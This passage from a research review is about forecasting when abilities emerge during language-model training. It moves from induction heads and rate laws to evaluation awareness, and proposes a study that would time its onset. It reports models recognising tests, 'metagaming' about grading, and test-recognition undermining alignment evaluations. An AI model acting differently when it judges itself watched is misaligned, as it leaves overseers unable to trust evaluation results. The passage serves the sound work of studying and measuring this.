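The delay of 975 steps held only for some training settings. Halving the learning rate made the delay 2.27 times as long, and halving the batch size made it 2.35 times as long. But the ratio of alarm time to onset time hardly changed. Across 80 runs, the alarm came at a median of 84.3% of the time to onset, and always between 74% and 90%. Howe therefore revised the rule to place the onset at 1.19 times the alarm time, with an interval of 1.11 to 1.36 times. The revised rule passed the test with a new learning rate.

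The revised rule is less precise. If the alarm comes at step 5,500, the original interval runs from 6,325 to 6,625. The revised one runs from 6,105 to 7,480, which is more than four times as wide and covers most of the range in which the original 30 runs reached induction. The revised rule is better when the training settings have changed, but for new seeds with the same settings it is barely more informative than forecasting the same date for every run.

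Howe does not know why the fraction is about 0.84, or whether it would hold for other abilities. In addition to the trap language and the changing delay, the paper lists these failures:

- On one set of grokking runs, no alarm could keep false alarms below 5%. Runs that never learned the general solution showed more signs of progress than successful runs did before their onsets.
- Alarm thresholds fitted to one kind of grokking task did not work on another.
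- A signal based on weight size worked well until Howe changed how the weights grew. Its median lead time then fell to zero.
- A probe that needed no labels seemed to give 34,200 steps of warning, but it had mostly detected which runs Howe had altered.
- Howe twice defined onset as half of a run's own maximum score, and a single unusual value late in training spoiled the definition.

The evidence comes from one ability in small models, and Howe recorded the predictions in a public code repository rather than an independent registry. Larger models show the same order of events. After 1 billion tokens, OLMo-2 had a previous-token head but could not yet copy, and by the next available checkpoint, at 21 billion tokens, it could. These checkpoints are too far apart to show more than the order.

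### A rate law borrowed from crystals

Dong (2026), in *The Kinetics of Training*, offers a theory of why a precursor gives warning. It borrows from nucleation, the process by which a crystal begins to form in a liquid. Small clusters of molecules usually dissolve, and a crystal grows only after enough molecules happen to line up at once. Dong argues that the last parts of a circuit must also line up at the same time, and that having all but one of them is worth nothing. The rate at which circuits form is then

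J = N × ν × σ(c) × e^(−βK) − D.

N is the number of attention heads still free to take on a role, and ν is how often training produces a new arrangement. The variable c is the share of the training data that rewards the ability, and σ(c) is zero below some minimum share and increases above it. K is the number of missing parts, β is the penalty for each part, and D is the rate at which incomplete or finished circuits break down.

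If the other terms are equal, a circuit with K parts takes e^(β(K−1)) times as long to form as a precursor with one part. Induction has two parts, so the ratio is e^β. Dong estimated this ratio as 1.241 from five Pythia models. If the previous-token head reaches a score of 0.5 at step 600, the rule predicts that the induction score will reach 0.5 at about step 745.

Dong then fixed this ratio and applied it to six other Pythia models. All six predictions were within 25% of the observed onset, with a median error of 5%. In OLMo-1B, which has a different design and training data, the ratio was 1.244. When Dong used random heads in place of the precursor, the predictions had an error of 42.5%.

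These tests are weaker than they look. Five of the six models differ from standard Pythia models only in having trained on deduplicated text, and Howe found that induction appears between the same two checkpoints in all five Pythia suites examined, so predicting the same date for every model would probably also have worked well. Howe also measured a previous-token score of 0.37 at step 512, so the precursor and the induction head may both have reached 0.5 between steps 512 and 1,000. If so, Dong interpolated both dates between the same two checkpoints, and no one watching the checkpoints could have used one date to forecast the other.

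Another of Dong's tests avoids this problem. It used only one attention score from step 512, before induction appeared, and its median error on the same six models was 12.8%. This is a real forecast, but its error also needs to be compared with the error from predicting a constant date.

The ratio of 1.24 is close to Howe's 1.19, but this may be a coincidence, since Howe's alarm triggers when the previous-token head scores 0.10 and Dong's rule triggers only when it scores 0.5.

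### Counting the missing parts

The theory's most relevant claim for joint representations is that the time until a circuit forms depends on how many of its parts are still missing, not on its total number of parts. Leap complexity gives no estimate once a network has found all the relevant inputs, so a rule for the remaining steps would be useful.

Dong tested the claim on parity tasks in which networks first learned some of the parts in stages and then had to learn the rest together. With three parts left to learn, the median wait was 4,550 steps for three-part circuits, 6,225 for four-part circuits and 5,412 for five-part circuits. The wait should have grown much more if total circuit size determined it.

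In Pythia models, Dong disabled one necessary part of a circuit at a time, in 32 cases covering seven abilities. A median of 17% of the ability remained. If ability grew in proportion to the number of working parts, between 50% and 83% would have remained. But a finished circuit can need all its parts even if they developed gradually and separately, so this is weak evidence about how circuits form.

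When the barrier is high, the theory also predicts memoryless waits, so a run that has already waited a long time is no closer to success than one that has just started. The law then gives the average wait but can't forecast a single run well, because individual runs should vary enormously. Among 30 runs with memoryless waits, the slowest would typically take around a hundred times as long as the fastest. In Howe's 30 runs, it took 1.31 times as long. Dong's own toy experiments also gave nearly fixed waits when the barrier was low and random ones when it was high. Induction may therefore be easy to forecast because it is not the kind of rare event the theory mainly describes.

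Changes to the training data can also invalidate a forecast. Dong further trained a 70-million-parameter model on text mixed with repeated passages. Induction appeared in none of the 12 runs where these passages made up 26% of the mix or less, but it appeared in 4 of 5 runs at 28%. The timing of the repeated passages also mattered. Models given them from the start learned induction in about 500 steps, while those first trained on plain text for 600 steps took about 1,100. After 3,600 steps of plain text, models did not learn it in a further 4,400 steps. The validation loss kept falling during the plain-text training, so it did not reveal the problem.

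Dong reports that the theory, with its constants fixed, predicted waits for two new combinations of settings to within 9%, but was wrong by 112% for a third, which was close to the minimum share of useful data. Dong also withdrew an estimate of β after discovering that the networks had solved the task by a shortcut with fewer parts. The central assumption behind memoryless waiting has not been proved for transformers.

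### Differences between seeds

Dong presents these forecasts as a counterexample to two other papers. One is *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, by Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026). They used Pythia models of five sizes, from 14 to 410 million parameters, with ten seeds for each size. For each task, they found the first checkpoint at which a model gave the right next token for a chosen prompt. On a task that required repeating an earlier pattern, this checkpoint varied widely between seeds. Some of the smaller models never succeeded, while all those with 160 or 410 million parameters did. Larger models also learned the task earlier on average, which does not happen in the formula of Aoyama and colleagues. The difference may arise because answering a particular prompt takes more than an induction head.

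Baherwani and colleagues then took the attention patterns from the first successful checkpoint and inserted them into the one before it. Changing up to 16 heads this way recovered most of the improvement. The rest of the earlier network was nearly ready, but it lacked the right attention patterns.

Baherwani and colleagues showed that model size and training settings do not determine the date. This is consistent with Howe's finding that a measurement taken during the run can account for much of the remaining variation, at least for induction in a small artificial setting. Dong's evidence is less direct because the six test models do not include repeated runs with different seeds.

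Howe writes that public model suites have only one run per configuration, so they can't be used to test forecasts for individual seeds. This is no longer true of small Pythia models, for which Baherwani and colleagues used multiple runs per configuration. However, the checkpoints from those runs are 1,000 steps apart after step 512, too widely spaced to test forecasts of induction. They would be better suited to abilities that appear tens of thousands of steps into training.

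A run that never learns an ability is harder to deal with than one that learns it late, so a forecast should include the probability that the ability will appear at all before training ends. In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) found that seeds can split into two groups, one that learns a task and one that does not. The split remained when they used continuous measures of loss. As models grow, the share of successful seeds rises gradually. If that share is 10% for a small model, 50% for a medium one and 95% for a large one, researchers who train one model of each size will probably see the smallest fail and the largest succeed, and may conclude that the ability switches on at some size in between.

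### Sudden does not mean unpredictable

*Phase Transitions in Attention* (Lavie, Fischer and colleagues, 2026), the other paper Dong disputes, analysed a one-layer network that learns to copy the previous token, and calculated which attention pattern best fits a given amount of data. In standard attention, the best pattern attended weakly to everything until about 300 training examples, then jumped to copying. In linear attention, the copying pattern developed smoothly. Dong reads the paper as concluding that sudden onset in standard attention is inherently unpredictable, which is a broader claim than its theory supports.

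One theory predicts the amount of data at which a jump occurs, and Lavie and colleagues confirmed the jump in networks trained with Adam. The theory describes which solution is best but doesn't predict how many steps an optimiser needs to find it.

The network in this theory learns the first step of induction, which is the precursor that Howe and Dong rely on for forecasting. If the precursor appears suddenly, a forecaster gets no warning of it, and the lead time is limited to the interval between the precursor and the full ability. In Howe's runs, the first 84% of the time to onset would then pass before anyone could make a forecast for an individual run.

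### Whether the metric creates the jump

Sudden onsets may also come from how researchers score an ability. In *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* (2022), Wei, Tay and colleagues called an ability emergent if small models lack it and larger ones have it, and concluded that researchers cannot predict such abilities by extrapolating from small models. Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo replied in 2023 that many of these jumps are artefacts of scoring. According to *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026), they found that accuracy could jump while continuous measures of the same outputs improved smoothly.

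*Brain in a Vat* (2023) explains the effect as the result of measuring a score of the form xⁿ at only a few points. If a model gets each token right with probability x, it gets a ten-token answer entirely right with probability x¹⁰. As x rises from 0.5 to 0.8 to 0.95, the share of perfect answers rises from 0.1% to 11% to 60%. The same effect appeared when Okawa and colleagues multiplied the scores for shape, colour and size.

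Critics reply that a measure can be smooth because it measures the wrong thing. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) objects to tracking only the probability of the correct option in a multiple-choice test, since the model also has to reject the wrong ones. It raises a similar objection to the Brier score, which adds up the squared errors in the probabilities. With four equally likely answers, a model that always puts 100% on the first option has an average Brier score of 1.5, and one that always puts 25% on each has 0.75, although neither has learned anything about the questions.

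Some jumps also remain when the metric is changed. *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (2025), a survey, gives examples including modular arithmetic and French–English translation. *Why are LLMs' abilities emergent?* (2025) quotes Du and colleagues' conclusion that abilities appear once the training loss falls to a certain level, and that this turning point remains under continuous metrics.

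The choice of metric cannot fully explain why induction appears abruptly. Howe measured how much better Pythia models predict random text when it repeats. This continuous measure rose from 0.022 to 9.7 nats between two checkpoints. Those checkpoints are nearly 500 steps apart, so the rise may still look smooth on a finer scale.

Most of this dispute concerns the difference between small and large models, not change during a single run, but it still matters for forecasting. If a continuous measure starts to improve early, a forecaster can extrapolate it to estimate when the score that matters will cross its threshold. If the measure stays flat until the onset, as copying nearly did in Howe's runs, the forecaster has to rely on a precursor.

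### Steps of a fair forecast

These studies suggest a procedure that would also work for a joint representation:

1. Define the event before training. Choose the measure, the test texts, an absolute threshold and the number of evaluations in a row that must pass it. For a joint belief about A and B, the measure could be the held-out regression for their covariance.
2. Develop the rule on one set of runs, then freeze every constant and publish the rule with a date before starting the test runs. An independent registry is better than the forecaster's own records.
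3. Train negative runs in which the event cannot happen. Include some in which A and B are useful separately but their correlation is absent from the data, because these are the most likely to cause false alarms. If none of the negative runs triggers an alarm, it takes 59 of them to conclude with 95% confidence that the false-alarm rate is below 5%.
4. For each test run, state the probability that the event will happen before training ends, and an interval for its date if it does. Record when the forecast was made, and do not change it afterwards.
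5. Score each run once, and report lead time, coverage (the share of onsets inside their intervals), interval width, missed events and false alarms together. One way to balance width against coverage for 90% intervals is to take the width and add 20 times the distance by which the interval misses, so that lower scores are better. An interval of 300 steps that misses by 100 then scores 2,300, which is worse than an interval of 1,375 steps that contains the onset.
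6. Compare the rule with simpler ones, including a constant date based on the training settings and an alarm based on the loss. A complicated rule is worth using only if it gives earlier warning or smaller errors.
7. Test the rule again after any change to the learning rate, batch size, optimiser or data mixture. A developer training one very large model cannot measure coverage on that run alone, so the error margins have to come from smaller runs, with extra allowance for the difference in scale.

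## Applying the method to self-location and situational awareness

### What the two terms cover

In 1979 the philosopher John Perry described following a trail of sugar around a supermarket to find the shopper with the torn sack, until he realised that he was that shopper. He had believed all along that the shopper with the torn sack was making a mess, but he stopped and rearranged his cart only when he believed it of himself. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Self-Locating Beliefs* (2022) uses this example to introduce beliefs about who, where and when one is, as opposed to beliefs about what the world is like. In an example from David Lewis, two gods know every fact about their world, but neither knows which of the two it is.

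Similarly, a language model could be trained on a lot of text about how companies train and test language models, yet not apply any of it to itself.

Situational awareness is broader, because it includes acting on such knowledge. *Exploring Consciousness in LLMs* (2025) adds the ability to draw inferences about one's situation. A forecaster needs to date the parts separately, because each has its own test:

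| Part | Example of a test |
|---|---|
| Knowing that it is a language model | Whether it answers questions about "you" as an AI |
| Recognising a test | Whether it can tell evaluations from ordinary use |
| Knowing the date and the stage | Whether it can tell training from deployment, and how long ago its training data ended |
| Acting on these | Whether its answers change when it takes itself to be under test |

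The best-known benchmark is the Situational Awareness Dataset, which Laine and colleagues published in 2024. It has over 13,000 questions in seven categories, including, according to *EvalDetectBench* (2026), one on whether short excerpts come from evaluation or deployment. A finished model's score doesn't show when situational awareness emerged during training, but testing successive checkpoints on the same questions could.

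*EvalDetectBench* also separates the capability to recognise a test from the propensity to think about tests and act on the conclusion. A model can correctly label somebody else's transcript as a test without recognising when it is being tested itself, just as Perry knew that some shopper was making a mess before he realised that he was the shopper.

### Whether any part needs a joint representation

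A test's implications for a model depend on who is being tested. Suppose a conversation has two participants, and the model assigns a probability of one half to being each participant and one half to each participant being the one tested. One text might establish that the tester is examining the model, and another that the tester is examining the other participant, without either revealing which participant is the model. Both texts leave the separate beliefs at one half, so only a joint belief can distinguish the case where the model is certainly under test from the case where it certainly is not.

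The date and the stage are probably also dependent factors, because a date well past the end of the training data is more likely in deployment than in training. As in the earlier example of the evaluation header, a model that learns one should revise its estimate of the other, which it cannot do with separate beliefs alone.

There is also a good case that separate beliefs usually suffice. Special markers in a chat show whose turn it is, so the model has little doubt about which participant it is. If it is 99% sure of that, and 50% sure that this participant is being tested, the probability that both are true is between 0.49 and 0.50. Multiplying the separate beliefs gives 0.495, so a joint belief could improve the estimate by at most half a percentage point.

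Ehrlich and colleagues hypothesise that a transformer trained on interacting agents will converge on a representation that needs no more dimensions than separate beliefs do. Their results support this best when the network can observe everything the agents do. But test designers often try to hide the signs of a test, and hidden information tends to make factors dependent.

A third possibility is that a model learns "I am under test" as a single feature. In the example with two participants, this feature is the interaction between which participant the model is and which one the tester is examining. Whether it counts as a joint representation therefore depends on which factors the forecaster uses, and the forecaster has to choose them before looking at the results.

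A model probably doesn't need a joint representation to recognise an obvious test in an ordinary chat. One would help when a test is disguised, when several AI agents share a conversation, or when the model has to infer the date from the stage. The model doesn't necessarily need one to act on what it knows, because later layers can combine separate beliefs.

### A test with two speakers and two settings

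To check a particular model, one can write several hundred conversations in four versions each, so that the other speaker is a human or an AI and the setting is ordinary use or a test. An additive model then predicts each cell from an overall average, one adjustment for the speaker and one for the setting. Whatever it fails to predict is the interaction. The refusal rates in this table are invented:

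| Speaker and setting | Refusals | Additive prediction | Left over |
|---|---|---|---|
| Human, ordinary use | 20% | 16% | +4 |
| Human, test | 30% | 34% | −4 |
| AI, ordinary use | 24% | 28% | −4 |
| AI, test | 50% | 46% | +4 |

The average prediction is 31%. It is 6 points higher for an AI speaker and 6 lower for a human speaker, and 9 points higher in a test and 9 lower in ordinary use. The interaction is 50 − 24 − 30 + 20 = 16 points, so the average plus these two effects differs from each cell by a quarter of that, or 4 points.

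With 100 independent conversations per cell, the standard error of the 16 points is about 9, so the result could easily be chance. With 400, it is about 4.5. Effects that add up in percentages may not add up in log-odds, but the choice of scale makes little difference here. With no interaction, the last cell would be 34% on the percentage scale and 35% on the log-odds scale, both far below 50%.

The same subtraction works on activations. Suppose that the average activation at some layer is (0, 0, 0) for a human in ordinary use, (3, 0, 0) for a human in a test, (0, 2, 0) for an AI in ordinary use and (3, 2, 1) for an AI in a test. The part left over is

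(3, 2, 1) − (0, 2, 0) − (3, 0, 0) + (0, 0, 0) = (0, 0, 1).

The interaction accounts for only 1.8% of the variance among the four averages, and two directions still hold more than 95% of that variance, so effective dimension would not reveal the interaction. Noise gives any interaction vector some length, so one should calculate the vector separately on two halves of the conversations and check that the two results point the same way.

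A non-zero result can still mislead, because nonlinear layers make most pairs of features slightly non-additive. It helps to compare the result with that of an unrelated pair, such as "the speaker is an AI" and "the text is about cooking", and to run the usual controls for probes. Because the four versions state the facts plainly, they test whether the network combines two labels. Testing whether it holds a correlated belief requires texts with incomplete evidence, for which researchers can calculate the right answer.

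Comparing the two measurements shows where the model combines its beliefs. If behaviour has an interaction but the activations at a given layer have none, later layers are combining separate beliefs. If both have one, researchers can test whether the model uses the leftover direction by deleting it and checking whether the 16-point interaction in behaviour shrinks.

### Crossed designs with real models

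Researchers have already crossed other pairs of factors in this way, and their results give reason to be cautious about probes. *Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) varied whether a prompt came from an evaluation and whether it had the rigid format of a benchmark question. It compared two linear probes on Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, one trained on the usual contrast between benchmark questions and casual requests and the other on all four combinations of the two factors. The table gives the share of prompts that each probe labelled as evaluations.

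| Prompt | Usual probe | Probe trained on all four groups |
|---|---|---|
| Benchmark question, benchmark format | 98.8% | 98.5% |
| Everyday request, benchmark format | 94.5% | 7.2% |
| Evaluation item, casual format | 0.0% | 100.0% |
| Everyday request, casual format | 0.0% | 0.0% |

The usual probe had learned to detect the format. It did not misclassify everyday requests rewritten in an academic tone without the format. The interaction is 4.3 points for this probe and −8.7 for the other, so each responds almost entirely to one factor.

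The second probe's success is weaker evidence than it looks, because the probe may have learned to recognise the datasets. Its casual evaluation items were all opening lines from one dialogue dataset, and Devbunova tested it on held-out prompts from the same datasets it was trained on. Neither probe labelled any prompt from two well-known collections of harmful requests as an evaluation.

The UK's AI Security Institute separated two other causes, the environment and the task, in the *UK AISI Alignment Evaluation Case-Study* (2026). It took tasks from its staff's real use of a coding agent and reran them in its evaluation software. Comparing these runs with the originals isolates the effect of the environment, and comparing them with purpose-built tests isolates the effect of the task. A full interaction test would also require running purpose-built test tasks in the real working environment.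 According to the study, some tests may be unavoidably recognizable from their tasks, because many of the risks arise only in high-stakes work that models probably don't yet do.

### Trends across finished models

Most evidence on evaluation awareness comes from comparing finished models. According to *EvalDetectBench*, Needham and colleagues asked nine leading models in 2025 to classify 1,000 transcripts from 61 sources. The best score was 0.83 overall and 0.95 on agent transcripts. These scores are on the same scale that Maruyama and Pace used, where chance is 0.5. Devbunova puts the human upper bound at about 0.92.

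Chaudhary and colleagues, in *Evaluation Awareness Scales Predictably in Open-Weights Large Language Models* (2025), probed models from 270 million to 70 billion parameters and fitted a power law to how well the probes separated evaluation prompts from deployment prompts as model size increased. Devbunova's objection applies to these probes, since larger models might just represent prompt formats more distinctly. Even if the law is right, it predicts how strongly a fully trained model of a given size will separate the two kinds of prompt, but not the training step at which the separation appears.

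Different measures of evaluation awareness also do not rise together. *Evaluation Awareness Is Not One Capability* (2026) compared several tests across 37 open models and found that they did not reflect a single underlying trait. Models' ability to label evaluations depended mostly on benchmark format. Models with about 8 billion parameters or more had a representation that did not depend on format and that researchers could use to steer them. The only strong link was that models better at detecting evaluations were less swayed by how a harmful request was framed (a rank correlation of −0.79, or −0.77 after controlling for size). Telling models that they were being tested helped weak models and hurt strong instruction-tuned ones. A forecast of "evaluation awareness" that does not name a measure could therefore be right by one measure and wrong by another.

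Developers' reports show why the date matters. The news site Transformer quotes the evaluator Apollo Research as saying that GPT-6 Astra recognised tests so often that its low rates of misbehaviour were not substantial evidence about its alignment. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) has a section on "metagaming", which includes a model's reasoning about how someone will grade or reward it. Mowshowitz's *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (2026) quotes OpenAI's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026) as finding that the next version, GPT-6.2 Astra, showed more signs of knowing it was being evaluated.

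Measured rates of evaluation awareness depend heavily on the prompts. *Predicting LLM Safety Before Release by Simulating Deployment* (2026) found signs of it in GPT-5.2 roughly a hundred to a thousand times as often in traditional alignment tests as in real traffic. In simulated deployments, the rates were within a factor of 2.6 of those in real traffic. The *Beam Model Technical Report* (2026) compares tests with real traffic in the same way, and adds that a model may be aware of a test without mentioning it. A forecaster should include ordinary traffic in the fixed set of texts, because otherwise a change in the tests could be mistaken for an onset.

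Few of these comparisons track change during training. In the talk *Eval Awareness is Becoming a Problem*, Marius Hobbhahn of Apollo Research quotes Anthropic's report, in the Claude Opus 4.5 system card, that verbalised awareness increased during training. Researchers need checkpoints to find out when the increase happened, and outside researchers have them only for open models.

### Open checkpoints before and after post-training

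After pretraining a language model on general text, developers usually train it further in stages. Supervised fine-tuning (SFT) uses example answers. Direct preference optimisation (DPO) uses pairs of answers, one preferred to the other. Reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) uses rewards based on a program's check of the model's answers.

*Who Put the I in AI?* (Šekrst, 2026) traced how models describe themselves across 66 pretraining checkpoints of Pythia and OLMo 2. Pythia's training text predates most chatbots. Only 62 of the 42,500 continuations from the 410-million-parameter Pythia model contained a first-person statement of being an AI, and all 62 were accidental.

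OLMo 2's pretraining text includes chatbot transcripts. Its 1-billion-parameter model produced no such statements after 1 billion tokens and some by 147 billion. Their frequency then levelled off for the rest of the model's 4 trillion training tokens. Nearly three quarters of them were responses to prompts asking for a story about a chatbot. Of all the model's continuations, 29% mentioned an AI in the third person. Šekrst interprets these results as showing that the model had learned to write about machines that talk about themselves without learning to speak as one.

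Post-training raised the ratio of continuations with first-person AI statements to those with third-person references from 0.065 over pretraining to 1.95 in the finished assistant. The assistant's self-description was still unstable. When asked whether it was conscious, it said no in 23 of 25 answers, but it said yes in 19 of 25 when told to ignore its guidelines. When asked to write diary entries "as yourself", it almost always described a human day. Most of the trained self-description disappeared without the markers that show whose turn it is.

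The training text helps explain the timing. The phrase "as an AI language model" never occurs in Pythia's training text. It occurs 0.28 times per billion tokens in a collection close to OLMo 2's pretraining text, and about 2,700 times per billion in OLMo 2's SFT data. At those rates, the phrase would have appeared roughly 1,100 times in pretraining and 1,700 times in one pass through the SFT data. Because the totals are similar, the relevant change was probably in the phrase's share of the training text, along with its place in the assistant's own turn. This resembles Dong's finding that induction may never form if it helps predict too little of the data.

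Recognition of tests develops differently. Heidari and colleagues applied a probe and a judge model to four stages of Olmo 3. The probe could separate evaluations from ordinary use in the base models, and did so better after SFT. The probe's direction changed between the base and later stages, with cosine similarities of 0.72 and 0.83 in the two model sizes, but barely changed between later stages, where the similarity was at least 0.998. The table gives the share of answers in which the judge found any sign that the model suspected a test.

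| Model | Base | After SFT | After DPO | Final reasoning model |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Olmo 3 7B | 0.5% | 3.7% | 2.5% | 3.2% |
| Olmo 3 32B | 0.9% | 3.4% | 3.8% | 6.1% |

The evaluation prompts and ordinary prompts differed in topic and style, and these differences may explain part of the probe's early success. Heidari and colleagues built the probe from matched pairs, which reduces the problem but does not remove it.

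*Tracing Eval-Awareness Emergence Through Training of OLMo 3* (Bharadwaj and Kirk, 2026) used more checkpoints and 444 harmful or adversarial prompts. At the end of pretraining, about 1.2% of the model's written reasoning mentioned a possible test. The rate was high throughout SFT, fell sharply after DPO, and rose about 1.5-fold on average over ten RLVR checkpoints.

Much of the SFT increase probably came from imitation, since 21% of the example answers to a sample of safety prompts mentioned a possible test. The fall after DPO is harder to explain. Bharadwaj and Kirk point out that only 8% of the preferred answers mentioned a test. But in the comments on *Tracing eval awareness emergence through training of OLMo 3*, a reader objects that DPO learns from the difference between preferred and rejected answers. Only 1.6% of the rejected answers mentioned a test, so DPO should have raised the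 rate. If so, simply counting mentions in the training data would have predicted a rise, when the rate actually fell. Another reader notes that some of the flagged passages concern a user testing the AI's limits, not a formal evaluation.

Bharadwaj and Kirk also checked whether the model's suspicion of being tested affected its behavior. For the same prompt, they compared refusals between answers that mentioned a test and answers that didn't. The difference generally grew during RLVR, but it varied so much that no clear onset is visible.

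A fourth measure changed at yet another stage. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* (2026) measured whether OLMo-3.1-32B could detect that researchers had altered its activations. Its detection rate minus its false-alarm rate was −11.5 points after SFT and +9.8 after DPO. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* compares a base model with its post-trained version and reports that post-training gave internal representations the assistant's point of view. Signs of the assistant's reactions, such as safety concerns, appeared while the model was still processing the user's message.

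These studies mostly identify the stage of training in which each part of situational awareness appears, and all of them describe the change after it happened. No one has published a forecast, made during a training run, of when any part would appear. None of these studies measured an interaction between the speaker and the setting.

### Learning a location

Small artificial environments allow a cleaner study. Ratzon and Barak (2025), in *Prediction horizon shapes representations in predictive learning*, trained networks to predict where a move would lead in a row of S places. The network receives its current place and a move of up to A steps in either direction. Each place has its own input unit, so the input doesn't show which places are neighbours.

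When A was small, the network could predict perfectly without arranging the places in order. When A was large enough, the activations of its last hidden layer formed an ordered curve that matched the row. The required A grew in proportion to S, and the network also had to be deep enough.

Long moves make the data simpler in one respect. The best linear fit from inputs to outputs then depends on fewer directions, and deep linear networks favour solutions that use few directions. For a version in which the row closes into a ring, Ratzon and Barak derived an estimate of the fit's dimension:

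S³ / [(2A + 1)(S² + 2AS + S − 4A² − 4A − 1)].

| Longest move A | 40 places | 80 places |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 7.2 | 15.1 |
| 4 | 3.8 | 8.1 |
| 8 | 1.9 | 4.0 |
| 16 | Outside the formula's range | 2.0 |

Doubling both the environment's size and the longest move leaves the dimension nearly unchanged. In one type of network, longer moves helped only up to a point, and the dimension began to rise again once the longest move (A) exceeded about half the environment's size (S).

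The onset in this study is a threshold in the task and the depth of the network, not a training step, and the formula does not predict how long training takes. It does suggest checking whether the training objective favours the representation at all before forecasting when the network will learn it.

The study is also a poor example of an interaction. In the linear networks, the hidden activations are the sum of one vector for the place and one for the move, so the four-cell test would show no interaction. A network can therefore represent a location that depends on two inputs without representing those inputs jointly. The network also receives its starting place as an input, so it never has to infer which of several places it is in.

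### What blocks a forecast

Researchers knew which component forms first for induction heads, but no one has identified a comparable precursor circuit for a model's ability to recognise that it is being tested. Separate representations of AI speakers and of tests are candidates, but they would probably cause false alarms, as in Howe's trap language. OLMo 2 wrote about AIs in the third person through trillions of tokens of pretraining without adopting their point of view, so an alarm based on that ability would have been false for almost all of pretraining.

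Text about AI systems in the training data creates a further problem, because a model can learn to imitate sentences such as "I may be in an evaluation", as Olmo 3 probably did during SFT. When such a sentence first appears, it shows that the model has learned the imitation, but the belief may have formed earlier, later or not at all. Heidari and colleagues found almost no relation between the probe's score on a given prompt and what the model wrote. Yet pushing activations along the probe's direction made several models mention tests more often, which suggests some connection between what the probe measures and what models write.

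Changes in training stage break the assumptions behind a calculated learning time, because a growth rate measured on web text may not hold on example dialogues. They also make a crude forecast hard to improve on, because anyone who knows the training schedule can predict that first-person AI language will become common soon after SFT begins, without measuring anything inside the network.

Large open models are usually trained only once. Bharadwaj and Kirk had several checkpoints within stages but no repeated runs with different seeds, so their data can't show whether runs with an earlier internal signal also have an earlier onset.

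### The smallest useful study

A first test could use the SFT stage of OLMo 2 1B. The model's developers have released the data and the training code, and *From Training Exposure to Membership Evidence* (2026) reports rerunning the later stages of the model's training with treated and control data. One pass through the SFT data would take about ten hours on a single A100 processor, assuming six operations per parameter per token and 40% efficiency. Thirty runs would take about 300 hours, plus measurement time.

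Natural data might contain no interaction to learn, so the researchers would create one by adding short dialogues between two speakers, one of whom is the assistant. Each dialogue has a heading that names either the first or the second speaker as the subject of a test, and the assistant is equally often in either position. The assistant ends its reply with one harmless code word if it is the subject and with another if it isn't. Neither the heading nor the assistant's position is enough on its own to predict the code word.

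| Group | What the code words depend on | Runs |
|---|---|---|
| Development | Whether the assistant is the subject of the test | 10 |
| Test | Whether the assistant is the subject of the test | 10 |
| Negative | One word on the assistant's position, another on whom the heading names | 10 |

The negative runs test whether the alarm goes off just because the network has learned both facts. In these runs, each fact is useful, but combining them is not.

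The main event would be the first of two consecutive checkpoints at which a probe can tell, on new dialogues, whether the assistant is the subject. At both checkpoints, the probe would have to outperform probes on the untrained network and on an unrelated pair of features by a margin set in advance. Correct code words would separately mark the onset of the behaviour. The alarm would require good probes for both facts and a smaller but repeatable rise in the interaction score. The rule's developers would set its delay using the ten development runs and then freeze it.

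If runs differed only in their seed, the onsets might be so close together that predicting the same date for every run would be as accurate as any alarm. The share of planted dialogues in the data should therefore vary between runs, perhaps from 1% to 5%, after a pilot to find shares at which the model learns the task. The simple forecast used for comparison should have access to that share. The internal signal is useful only if it predicts the onset more accurately than this forecast, and does so long before the onset occurs.

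Ten test runs would support only a modest conclusion about coverage, as Howe's ten did. If ten negative runs produced no false alarms, the true false-alarm rate could still be as high as 26% at 95% confidence. That would be enough to decide whether a larger study is worthwhile.

Two existing resources could extend the test to behaviour that no one planted. cbai-eval-awareness' *OLMo-3-32B SFT* provides checkpoints from steps 0, 25, 50, 75 and 100 of a rerun of Olmo 3's fine-tuning. These checkpoints cover the beginning of the stage where mentions of testing become common. *Mechanisms of Introspective Awareness* reproduced the effect of DPO on detection by training a small number of added weights on only 5,000 examples. Researchers could repeat that training with many seeds, save frequent checkpoints, and forecast when each model will first become better than chance at detecting changes to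 its activations.
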